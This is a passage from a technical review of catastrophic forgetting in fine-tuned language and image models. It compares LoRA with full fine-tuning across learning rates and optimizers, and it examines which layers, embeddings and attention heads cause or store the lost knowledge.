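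Sawada and Goyal also found that LoRA adapters with a nominal rank of 896 had an effective rank of only 361. Effective rank is higher when a change is spread more evenly over its directions. If four directions have equal strength, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% of the total strength and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2. When Sawada and Goyal rewarded adapters for spreading their changes more evenly, the models forgot far less encyclopedia text, although the share of the change that lay in intruder-like directions stayed about the same (97%, compared with 96% before). So the number or total strength of intruder dimensions can't fully explain forgetting.

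Rank 896 is the highest possible for the matrices in this experiment, so LoRA could have made any change that ordinary training could. Yet standard LoRA learned the mixture better (a perplexity of 4.77, against 5.64 for ordinary training) and forgot more encyclopedia text (19.6 against 16.6). There was only one run of ordinary training, but the result suggests that expressing a change as the product of two matrices affects the weights that training produces, even when the rank is not limited.

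### Full fine-tuning with the learning rate swept

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) challenged the 2024 result by comparing whole learning-forgetting frontiers. They tried four or five learning rates for each method and tested checkpoints throughout each run. They used Llama-2-7B, with LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and a 123-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture that they pretrained themselves, with ranks from 4 to 128.

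For every LoRA checkpoint in these experiments, there was a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better tradeoffs between learning and forgetting, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank protected old knowledge. At the learning rate where each method learned best, LoRA again learned less and forgot less, so both results can be correct. Lowering the learning rate can also make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, and on these models that worked better than switching to LoRA.

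The challenge may not extend to programming, because Liu and colleagues list LoRA settings only for mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off. A learning-rate sweep could eliminate LoRA's large advantage on programming questions, but Liu and colleagues don't test that.

### Matching the pretraining optimizer

The frontier for full fine-tuning also depended on the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 model with AdamW and another with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each matrix's change as a whole. They then fine-tuned each model separately with each optimizer on mathematics, instructions and programming. Using the same optimizer as in pretraining always gave the best frontier.

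They explain this with a simplified version of the second-order estimate, in which the forgetting caused by changing one layer is proportional to

½ × average of |ΔW x|²

where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights and x is an input that the layer receives on old text. A change is harmless if it has no effect on those inputs.

Pretraining with AdamW produced sparser inputs, with more of their strength concentrated in a few coordinates. AdamW, like Adam, moves each weight by roughly η per step, so if an input of length 1 lies entirely in one coordinate, one step can change an output by at most about η. If the same length is spread evenly over 100 coordinates of 0.1 each, the limit is about 100 × 0.1 × η = 10η. AdamW's updates therefore change outputs least for the kind of input that AdamW pretraining produces. Muon limits the change for any input of a given length, however it is spread,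 which suits the less sparse inputs that Muon pretraining produces.

Under several simplifying assumptions, Liu and colleagues proved that fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gives close to the least possible forgetting for a given amount of learning, and that LoRA generally doesn't. They tested pretraining with Muon only at GPT-2 scale. Optimizer mismatch doesn't easily explain the 2024 results of Biderman and colleagues, because they fine-tuned with Lion, which Liu and colleagues place in the same family as AdamW, the optimizer used to pretrain Llama 2.

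### LoRA at a low learning rate

Marek and colleagues also tested LoRA on a 205-million-parameter model. As in one of their replay experiments, they pretrained the model on 30 billion tokens of web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, stopping early to prevent overfitting. The model learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and forgot more.

The experiment used the same low learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, so this setting probably held back its learning. It is less likely to have increased LoRA's forgetting, because lower rates usually reduce forgetting. With one run shown per method, the experiment can't establish which method is better in general, but it shows that a model can learn less without forgetting less.

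### Two 2026 results that seem to favour LoRA

In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (October 2026), Li, Lu and Liu compared LoRA with five other methods that train a small number of parameters. They chose the learning rate separately for each method and repeated each run with three random seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or programming, and trained an image generator to draw a particular cat. LoRA forgot least in nine of the twelve settings: four of six in mathematics, both in programming and three of four for images.

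The amounts of forgetting were small, but the differences between methods could be large in proportion. When Llama was fine-tuned on programming, its loss on encyclopedia text rose by 0.011 nats with LoRA and 0.043 with PiSSA. Like LoRA, PiSSA trains two thin matrices, but it starts them from the strongest directions of the original matrix. PiSSA scored higher than LoRA on one programming test (40.5% against 37.0%) and slightly lower on the other.

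Li and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so their results don't conflict with the frontiers found by Liu and colleagues. LoRA can be the best of the methods that train few parameters and still be worse than full fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate.

The largest reported gap in LoRA's favour comes from *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026). BERT, an early language model, learned four binary text-classification tasks in a row. Accuracy on the first three tasks later fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA. But the final average accuracy over all four tasks was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%).

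Adding back the lost points gives each model's average score just after training on each task, which was about 79% for full fine-tuning (64.5 plus three quarters of 19.9) and about 60% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% on average on the standard validation data for these tasks, so the LoRA model may have learned almost nothing that it could forget. Pandey used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, which was probably too low for LoRA.

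A longer run with six tasks gave similar evidence. On one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the LoRA model's accuracy fell by 36 to 38 points. About 68% of the sentence pairs in the validation data match, so if a model switched from always answering yes to always answering no, its accuracy would fall from 68% to 32%, a drop of about 36 points.

Pandey also found that forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, with or without LoRA. Training only the final classifier led to 3.1 points of forgetting, compared with 2.6 for LoRA in the same set of runs. Pandey concludes that freezing matters more than low rank. But these figures don't include accuracy on each new task, so the frozen models may also have forgotten less because they learned less.

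### What each comparison held equal

| Study | Learning rates | Basis of comparison | Result for LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | The rate at which each method learned best | Same data, several training lengths | Forgot less on programming; worse trade-off in mathematics |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues | Several in one test | Similar accuracy on the new task | Usually forgot less on one task; forgot more at high rates and over six tasks |
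| Liu and colleagues | Four or five per method | Whole frontier | Worse than full fine-tuning in mathematics |
| Marek and colleagues | One low rate for all | Same data, early stopping | Learned less and forgot more |
| Pandey | One low rate for all | Same data, three passes per task | Forgot far less but probably learned very little |
| Li and colleagues | Chosen separately for each method | Similar numbers of trained parameters, no full fine-tuning | Forgot least in 9 of 12 settings |

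LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning when each method uses the learning rate at which it learns best. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't mean that LoRA offers a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. In mathematics, the evidence favours full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. On programming questions, LoRA forgets less even when both methods have learned the same amount, and this is still unexplained.

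Weak controls are common in this field. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that proposed methods that train few parameters. Only seven papers made clear that each method's learning rate was chosen from at least three candidates using separate validation data.

### What LoRA can reveal about storage

If LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning in some setting, the old knowledge might lie in directions that LoRA's change doesn't affect, which would be evidence of separable storage. But LoRA might simply have changed the model less, in which case the result wouldn't be evidence about how the model stores knowledge.

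The formula for |ΔW x|² helps separate these explanations. If old inputs have length 1 and point in random directions in n dimensions, its average is the squared length of ΔW divided by n, whatever the rank of ΔW. In a layer 4,096 wide, a full-rank change of length 8 that is spread evenly moves every output by 8/√4,096 = 0.125. A rank-one change of the same length moves a typical output by about the same amount, though it moves the output by 8 for an input exactly along its direction. At equal length, low rank therefore doesn't reduce the average damage to outputs for random inputs.

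LoRA can do less damage than this only if its weight change ΔW has a smaller norm or if the old inputs lie mostly outside the directions to which ΔW responds. To tell which, researchers could train with both methods to the same loss on new data, then compare |ΔW x| on old text with the value expected for random inputs, given the norm of ΔW. If |ΔW x| were much lower than expected, that would suggest that the old and new material use different directions. Repeating the measurement on successive pretraining checkpoints would show whether pretraining increases that separation. None of these comparisons reports such a test.

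The comparison would also need both methods to train the same layers. LoRA usually leaves the output layer frozen, and forgetting increases sharply when that layer is trained too, so some of LoRA's advantage may come from which layers it trains.

Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the location of a change in the weights affects forgetting. In the language models, PiSSA caused more forgetting than LoRA at the same learning rate and with a similar number of trained parameters, although PiSSA may also have changed the weights more. Li and colleagues then restored the original directions of the fine-tuned matrices in three groups, from strongest to weakest. For every method, restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting the most.

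The effect on the new skill differed between models. Restoring the strongest directions after LoRA training lowered Qwen's accuracy in mathematics by about one point and Llama's by 27. Most of Qwen's new performance didn't depend on the changes that did the most damage to old text, as would be expected if storage were separable, but much of Llama's did. However, Qwen may have lost less because it had less to learn in the first place. In the programming experiments, LoRA raised its score on one test by only one point, compared with five for Llama.

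## Which layers and parameters carry the loss

If pretraining stores different knowledge in separate places, later training might damage some parts of a network and leave others alone. Researchers have looked for the damaged parts since 2020, and collectively they have pointed to nearly every part. Their findings differ because the location of the damage varies with the network and the data, and also because their tests measure different things.

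### Early and late layers in image networks

In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues ran three tests on image classifiers that learned five categories and then five others. First, they compared each layer's activations on the same images before and after the second task. Activations near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a lot. Next, they froze the layers nearest the input during the second task, and the networks still learned it well. Finally, they trained every layer on the second task, then reset some layers to their values from the end of the first. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting those nearest the input. They concluded that the later layers were the main source of forgetting.

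Only the reset test bears directly on that conclusion. A layer's activations can change without harm if the next layer can still use them correctly, and Ramasesh and colleagues describe a training method that allows arbitrarily large changes in the later layers. Freezing the early layers showed that a network can learn the second task without changing them, but not that their changes are harmless when they are free to train. Resetting a layer tests for damage, but it combines layers from two different points in training. If the reset doesn't help, that layer may be undamaged, or the layers above it may have adapted to its new output.

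Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, ran a similar test on VGG-19, a plain 19-layer image network, and got the opposite result. The first seven layers were nearly enough to tell categories apart, since a simple classifier attached to the seventh layer reached at least 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compressed what they received. They trained the network on two tasks of five categories each, then combined the early layers from one stage of training with the tunnel from the other.

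| Early layers saved after | Tunnel saved after | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 92.0% | 56.8% |
| First task | Second task | 92.5% | 58.0% |
| Second task | Second task | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Second task | First task | 50.7% | 93.7% |

Swapping the tunnel made almost no difference, so the changes in the early layers caused nearly all the forgetting. But those layers still retained some information about the first task. A new classifier trained on their output reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for one trained on the tunnel's output.

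Masarczyk and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree partly because Ramasesh and colleagues used a VGG network a quarter of the usual width, which had less excess capacity and so less of a tunnel. The number of categories also mattered. When VGG-19 learned seven categories and then three, swapping in later layers from the second stage did reduce accuracy on the first task. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports similar variation in image networks trained from scratch on data with misleading cues. The dataset and network design together explained about half of the differences in where forgetting occurred.

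The tunnel is also evidence against the simplest version of the spare-capacity view. When Masarczyk and colleagues added layers to a fully connected network, the number of useful layers stayed the same and the extra ones became part of the tunnel. Shorter VGG networks learned about as well as VGG-19 and forgot much less, as long as they kept enough layers to tell the categories apart. Unused layers therefore gave no protection against forgetting, at least in networks without pretraining.

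### Conflicting reports about language models

The body of a language model alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which then transform the result separately at each position. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, training only the attention layers taught new skills with little forgetting. Training the MLP layers also caused little forgetting if the last matrix in each one, which writes the layer's result back into the hidden state, stayed frozen.

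Other work favours training the middle layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LoRA on different layers of OLMo 2 13B by measuring perplexity on two sets of instructions. LoRA on the middle layers gave 14.54 and 13.60, closer to the original model than LoRA on the last layers (14.65 and 13.72) or on all layers (14.70 and 13.76). The differences are only about 1%, and perplexity on instructions is an indirect measure of what a model retains from pretraining.

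Some studies locate forgetting by looking for the layers that changed most. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) is one example. Its first version, from January, attributed early forgetting mainly to attention in the lower layers, followed by drift in the middle layers. A later version, from mid-2026, covers a different set of models and finds the greatest vulnerability in MLP layers from the middle of the network onwards. The later version ranks layers by how far their weights moved, divided by how similar their activations remained. A high score shows that a layer changed a lot, but not that the change caused any forgetting. The January version also describes recording gradient and representation statistics from proprietary models through their providers' fine-tuning services,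 which don't normally expose such data. The later version states that the internal weights of such models are inaccessible and relies on their outputs.

### Measuring damage by preventing it

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, used a more direct test. They trained a model on new text as usual, then repeated the run with one group of weights frozen at its pretrained values. The group's causal share is the fraction of forgetting that disappears:

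causal share = 1 − (forgetting with the group frozen / forgetting in the ordinary run)

In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, ordinary training raised the loss on old text by 0.355 nats. Freezing one group of weights reduced that rise to about 0.224 nats, so the group had a causal share of 37%.

The causal shares of different parameter groups need not add up to 100%. If two groups do damage only when both change, freezing either one prevents all of it, so each has a share of 100%. If either group could do all the damage without the other, freezing just one prevents none of it, so each has a share of zero.

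In the main experiments, Han and colleagues trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay and measured the average rise in loss on English and code. They divided each model into three parts. The input embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. The output embeddings are the rows of the final matrix, one per token, that turn the last hidden state into scores for the next token. The body is everything in between. They sorted the weights within each part by typical gradient size and froze one group at a time. The table gives the causal shares, with the change in how much Korean the model learned in brackets.

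| Model | Output embeddings with the smallest gradients | Equal number of body weights, smallest gradients first | Body weights with larger gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% (+5.2%) | 11.2% (+7.5%) | 56.3% (−40.7%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% (+2.0%) | 0.4% (+0.2%) | 43.8% (−23.8%) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% (+0.1%) | 2.9% (−0.4%) | 57.0% (−13.5%) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% (+1.6%) | 4.4% (−0.4%) | 25.5% (−1.0%) |
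| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% (+4.4%) | 12.3% (−9.4%) | 26.8% (−36.3%) |

In five models that Han and colleagues trained on Korean text, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as without freezing. Freezing the matching group of input embeddings made almost no difference. The frozen output embeddings belonged mostly to tokens that were rare or absent in the Korean text. Freezing the output embedding of every token that appeared fewer than 1,000 times removed 38% to 71% of the forgetting.

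A sixth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it. Its loss on old text rose by more than 3 nats, and freezing the output embeddings didn't help. At a lower learning rate, the output embeddings had a causal share of 68.8%.

Han and colleagues conclude that forgetting and learning occupy separate regions of the model, but the last column of the table doesn't fully support that. In three of the five models, freezing the body weights with larger gradients reduced forgetting more than freezing the output embeddings did. Most of these models also learned much less Korean, which would reduce forgetting by itself, but OLMo's forgetting fell by about a quarter while it learned only 1% less. In TinyLlama, the causal shares of the output embeddings, the larger-gradient body weights and another group of body weights add up to 122%, so their contributions to forgetting must overlap.

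### Why the embeddings of absent tokens move

At each position in the new text, the gradient for a token's output embedding is

(p − 1) × h if the token comes next

p × h if it does not

where p is the probability the model gave the token and h is the last hidden state. Training moves weights against the gradient, so the embedding of the correct token moves towards h and all the others move away from it. A token that never appears in the new text is only ever pushed away. If the model gives an English word a probability of 0.0001 at each position in a Korean text, each push is tiny, but the pushes all tend to lower the word's score.

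Adam's rescaling of updates, described earlier, makes these tiny pushes matter. At a learning rate of η, the step for each weight is about

η × m / (√v + ε)

where m is the running average of recent gradients and √v is their typical size. The constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is always 10⁻⁷, then m and √v are both 10⁻⁷ and the step is 0.91η. A weight with a steady gradient a thousand times larger moves only about 10% further.

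A token's input embedding receives a gradient only when the token appears in the text. In the models with separate input and output embeddings, 35% to 51% of the input weights never received a gradient during the Korean training, while every output weight did.

The movements that Han and colleagues measured fit this explanation. Over 120 steps, the weights with the smallest gradients moved in a fairly consistent direction. Their net movement was 67% to 90% of the total distance they travelled, compared with 25% to 43% for the weights with the largest gradients. The output embeddings of absent tokens also moved together, with one shared direction accounting for 66% to 81% of their squared movement. For frequent tokens, the most common direction accounted for 3% to 13%.

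The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to raise ε. With ε at 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸, a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ moves only about 0.001η per step. When Han and colleagues made this change for the output embeddings alone, it removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and on average the models learned Korean as well as with the smaller ε. The exceptions were two of the six Pythia-410M runs, which kept most of their forgetting and learned less. In Qwen, cutting the learning rate of the embeddings to a tenth removed 67.5% of the forgetting. Like the learning-rate comparisons by Rofin and colleagues, these results support the view that the fine-tuning step affects forgetting regardless of how the model stores its knowledge.

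Han and colleagues also tested Pythia-6.9B on five standard benchmarks after training it on mathematical text with a little replay. Its average score fell from 65.9% to 62.7% after ordinary training but only to 65.4% with a higher ε (10⁻⁵ in this experiment), which is 84% less forgetting. Much of the benefit came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the model trained with the higher ε beat the original by four points. Without LAMBADA, the reduction in forgetting is 55%.

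### When the new data use familiar words

How much a model forgot depended on how well the new text covered the vocabulary of the old. Han and colleagues measured poor coverage as the share of positions in the old text where the correct token appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% for mathematical text, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.043 to 0.080 to 0.657 nats. Much of the jump for Korean came from a higher learning rate, which they estimate made forgetting about four times as large. At the lower rate, Korean would still have caused roughly twice as much forgetting as code.

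The order was the same in two other models. But when Han and colleagues compared models, the vocabulary gap poorly predicted how much each would forget, because models with the same gap could forget very different amounts.

Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models and Qwen on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, and on KoAlpaca, its Korean counterpart. Fine-tuning on English instructions leaves few common English words untrained, and most of the forgetting in that case had other causes. The table shows how much forgetting each change removed, as a range across the models.

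| Change to training | English instructions | Korean instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the MLP layers | 28% to 45% | 8% to 48% |
| Freeze the attention layers | 7% to 17% | 16% to 43% |
| Raise ε for the output embeddings | 6% to 15% | 30% to 43% |
| Freeze all the output embeddings (Pythia only) | 0% to 3% | −4% to −2% |

With English instructions, freezing the MLP layers reduced forgetting the most, but the models learned 4% to 15% less. With Korean instructions, freezing these layers reduced learning by 16% to 26%, while raising ε for the output embeddings barely reduced it.

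The role of attention is unresolved. With Korean instructions, freezing the attention layers of Pythia-410M removed 43% of the forgetting, more than raising ε did (30%), and the model learned almost as much. But attention contains a large share of the model's weights, and freezing it also changes the hidden states that reach the output layer. Freezing attention may therefore have prevented some of the same forgetting as raising ε. Han and colleagues say that their experiments can't show whether attention contributes separately to forgetting.

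The last row of the table shows that freezing all the output embeddings removed no forgetting in the Pythia models, even though slowing down the ones with small gradients removed about 30%. Han and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of frequent tokens change during training in ways that help preserve performance on the old text, and that freezing all the embeddings prevents these changes as well as the harmful ones. But in their Korean pretraining experiment with TinyLlama, freezing the whole output layer and raising ε each removed 47% of the forgetting, so this explanation can't apply everywhere.

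Differences in the training data could also explain some of the disagreement about early layers. In the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, freezing the lowest layers preserved many of the old answers. When Han and colleagues froze the lowest six blocks of Qwen during Korean training, the model forgot slightly more and learned 11% less. The old and new biographies presumably shared much of their vocabulary, whereas Korean and English text do not.

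### LoRA with a trainable output layer

Han and colleagues used a rank-16 adapter on Qwen to test how much LoRA's low forgetting depends on its frozen output layer. With the output layer frozen, training on Korean raised the loss on old text by 0.121 nats. When they trained the output layer too, the rise was 2.820 nats, 23 times as large. Raising ε for that layer reduced the rise to 0.252 nats, and the model learned more Korean than with either of the other LoRA settings.

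Qwen uses one table for both its input and output embeddings, so training the output layer separately also untied the two. Forgetting still rose 16-fold in TinyLlama, which has separate tables.

These runs used a learning rate of 0.001, which suited LoRA but was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. At that rate, freezing the output layer doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. When Han and colleagues trained the whole body of TinyLlama with the output layer frozen, the loss on old text rose by 5.129 nats, compared with 0.062 for LoRA. LoRA's limits on how the body can change must therefore have prevented a great deal of damage. The comparison with a trainable output layer shows that freezing this layer is one condition for LoRA's low forgetting, but not that it is the whole reason.

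### Why later repair failed

Han and colleagues tested whether the damage was still in the output embeddings at the end of training, in which case undoing their movement should restore the old performance. They first removed the shared direction in which the embeddings of absent tokens had moved. Across three models, the best partial removal recovered 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting. Complete removal recovered almost nothing or made forgetting slightly worse, and it erased between 8% and 134% of the models' gains in Korean (above 100%, a model ended up worse at Korean than before training).

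Keeping only the shared direction and removing the rest of the movement increased forgetting to 1.6–2.4 times its earlier level. Han and colleagues infer that the smaller, separate changes they removed had been compensating for the shared one. Preventing the movement during training avoids the damage, but by the end of training the model has adapted to it.

Resetting the embeddings of absent tokens to their original values was even worse. In a run with 1% replay, it increased forgetting by 12% after 6.7 million tokens of Korean training and by 69% after 40 million. Moving all of the model's weights halfway back to their original values reversed 81% of the forgetting, but it also undid 30% of the new learning. This reverses part of the shared movement and part of the adaptation to it at the same time.

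The reset test by Ramasesh and colleagues and the freezing test by Han and colleagues therefore measure different things. A group of weights can cause much of the forgetting during training even if restoring those weights afterwards makes the model worse.

### Attention heads under two training methods

An attention layer has many heads, each of which selects and combines information from earlier tokens in its own way. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tracked which heads Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used before and after training on science questions. The study compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it generates itself.

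To find the attention heads that mattered, researchers altered a question, for example by changing the molecule it asked about. They then copied the activity of selected heads from one version of the question to the other and searched for a small set, called a circuit, that could change the model's answer as intended. The circuit contained 297 heads in the original model, about 265 after supervised fine-tuning and about 296 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning kept 52% of the heads in the original circuit and reinforcement learning kept 68%.

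Chance alone would produce much of that overlap, because each circuit includes about half of the model's heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning contains 46% of all heads, so a random selection of that size would include, on average, 46% of the original circuit. The same calculation gives 51% for reinforcement learning. The retained share is 6 percentage points above chance for supervised fine-tuning and 17 points above for reinforcement learning. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report repeating the search on the unchanged model, which would show how much of the apparent loss came from the search method.

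Training did not appear to change the most important heads more than others. The correlation between a head's importance in the original model and the change in its place in the circuit was −0.125 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.022 for reinforcement learning. During supervised fine-tuning, heads dropped out of the circuit in all layers, but more did so from the middle of the network onwards.

This is weak evidence about where old knowledge is lost, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues used chemistry questions to find the circuits, and those questions belong to the new task. A model could answer them with different heads and still use the old heads for everything else. The two training methods also weren't independent, because reinforcement learning started from the supervised fine-tuned model. Taken literally, the figures mean that some heads returned to the circuit during reinforcement learning.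 But the published training curves show both methods starting with the full original circuit, which doesn't fit that order of training.

The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its predictions had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. It also learned the new task more slowly. Rojas Nunez and colleagues tested only one model and did not examine its MLP layers.

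### Where damage occurs and where knowledge is stored

A group of weights can cause forgetting without storing the forgotten knowledge. Suppose the body of a model produces a hidden state that clearly points to "Paris" as the next word. If Korean training has pushed the output embedding of "Paris" away from typical hidden states, a Korean word may score higher and the model will give the wrong answer. Freezing that embedding would have prevented the mistake, even though the fact that Paris is the right answer is stored elsewhere. This would be suppression, as in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. Han and colleagues did not test whether the hidden states still contained the old knowledge, so their causal shares show which weights caused the loss but not where the knowledge is stored.

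The most common way to look for stored facts has a similar weakness. In activation patching, researchers garble the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in", then copy in one layer's hidden state from a run with the intact prompt. If the model answers "Seattle" again, they conclude that this hidden state carried the fact. But *TULIP* (2026), a paper on removing chosen facts from models, points out that the later layers may have supplied the answer themselves, since the model had also learned the fact. The paper therefore copies hidden states into a model that never learned the facts. When the hidden states came from beyond a certain layer, this second model could produce the answers as well as the first. The later layers were evidently reading out facts that earlier layers had already retrieved, so damage to the later layers could hide a fact without erasing it. The layer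 where this began varied widely between inputs, which is a reason to distrust any claim that knowledge in general is stored in one set of layers.

The best place to change a fact can also differ from the place that patching identifies. *Behemoth* (2026) tests this in models trained on invented facts. Patching identified the first MLP layer as the most important when the models processed the subject of a fact. A method that calculates a direct edit to the weights also worked best there. But with ordinary fine-tuning, training the last blocks did the least harm to the model's accuracy.

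Localized damage is therefore weak evidence about whether pretraining makes storage separable. Han and colleagues found a large group of weights that they could freeze to reduce forgetting without reducing learning, as separable storage would allow. But this separation comes from the design of the network, because every language model of this kind, pretrained or not, has one output embedding per token, and a model has little need to change the embeddings of English words to learn Korean.

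The same result is stronger evidence against the idea that models forget because they lack capacity. Freezing weights leaves a model with less capacity for new material, yet these models learned just as much Korean and forgot a third to a half less. Too little capacity can't have caused the forgetting that freezing prevented.

The body is a better place to look for separation that pretraining might have produced, since its weights are not assigned to individual tokens in advance. One could repeat the freezing experiment at successive pretraining checkpoints, training each model to the same loss on the new text. If pretraining separates knowledge, later checkpoints should have more body weights that can be frozen to prevent forgetting without reducing learning. So far, the only results come from two finished models that Han and colleagues trained on English instructions with a higher ε for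 the body. Qwen forgot 36% less and learned almost as much as before. Pythia-1.4B forgot 33% less but also learned 7% less, and it had forgotten about twice as much as Qwen to begin with.
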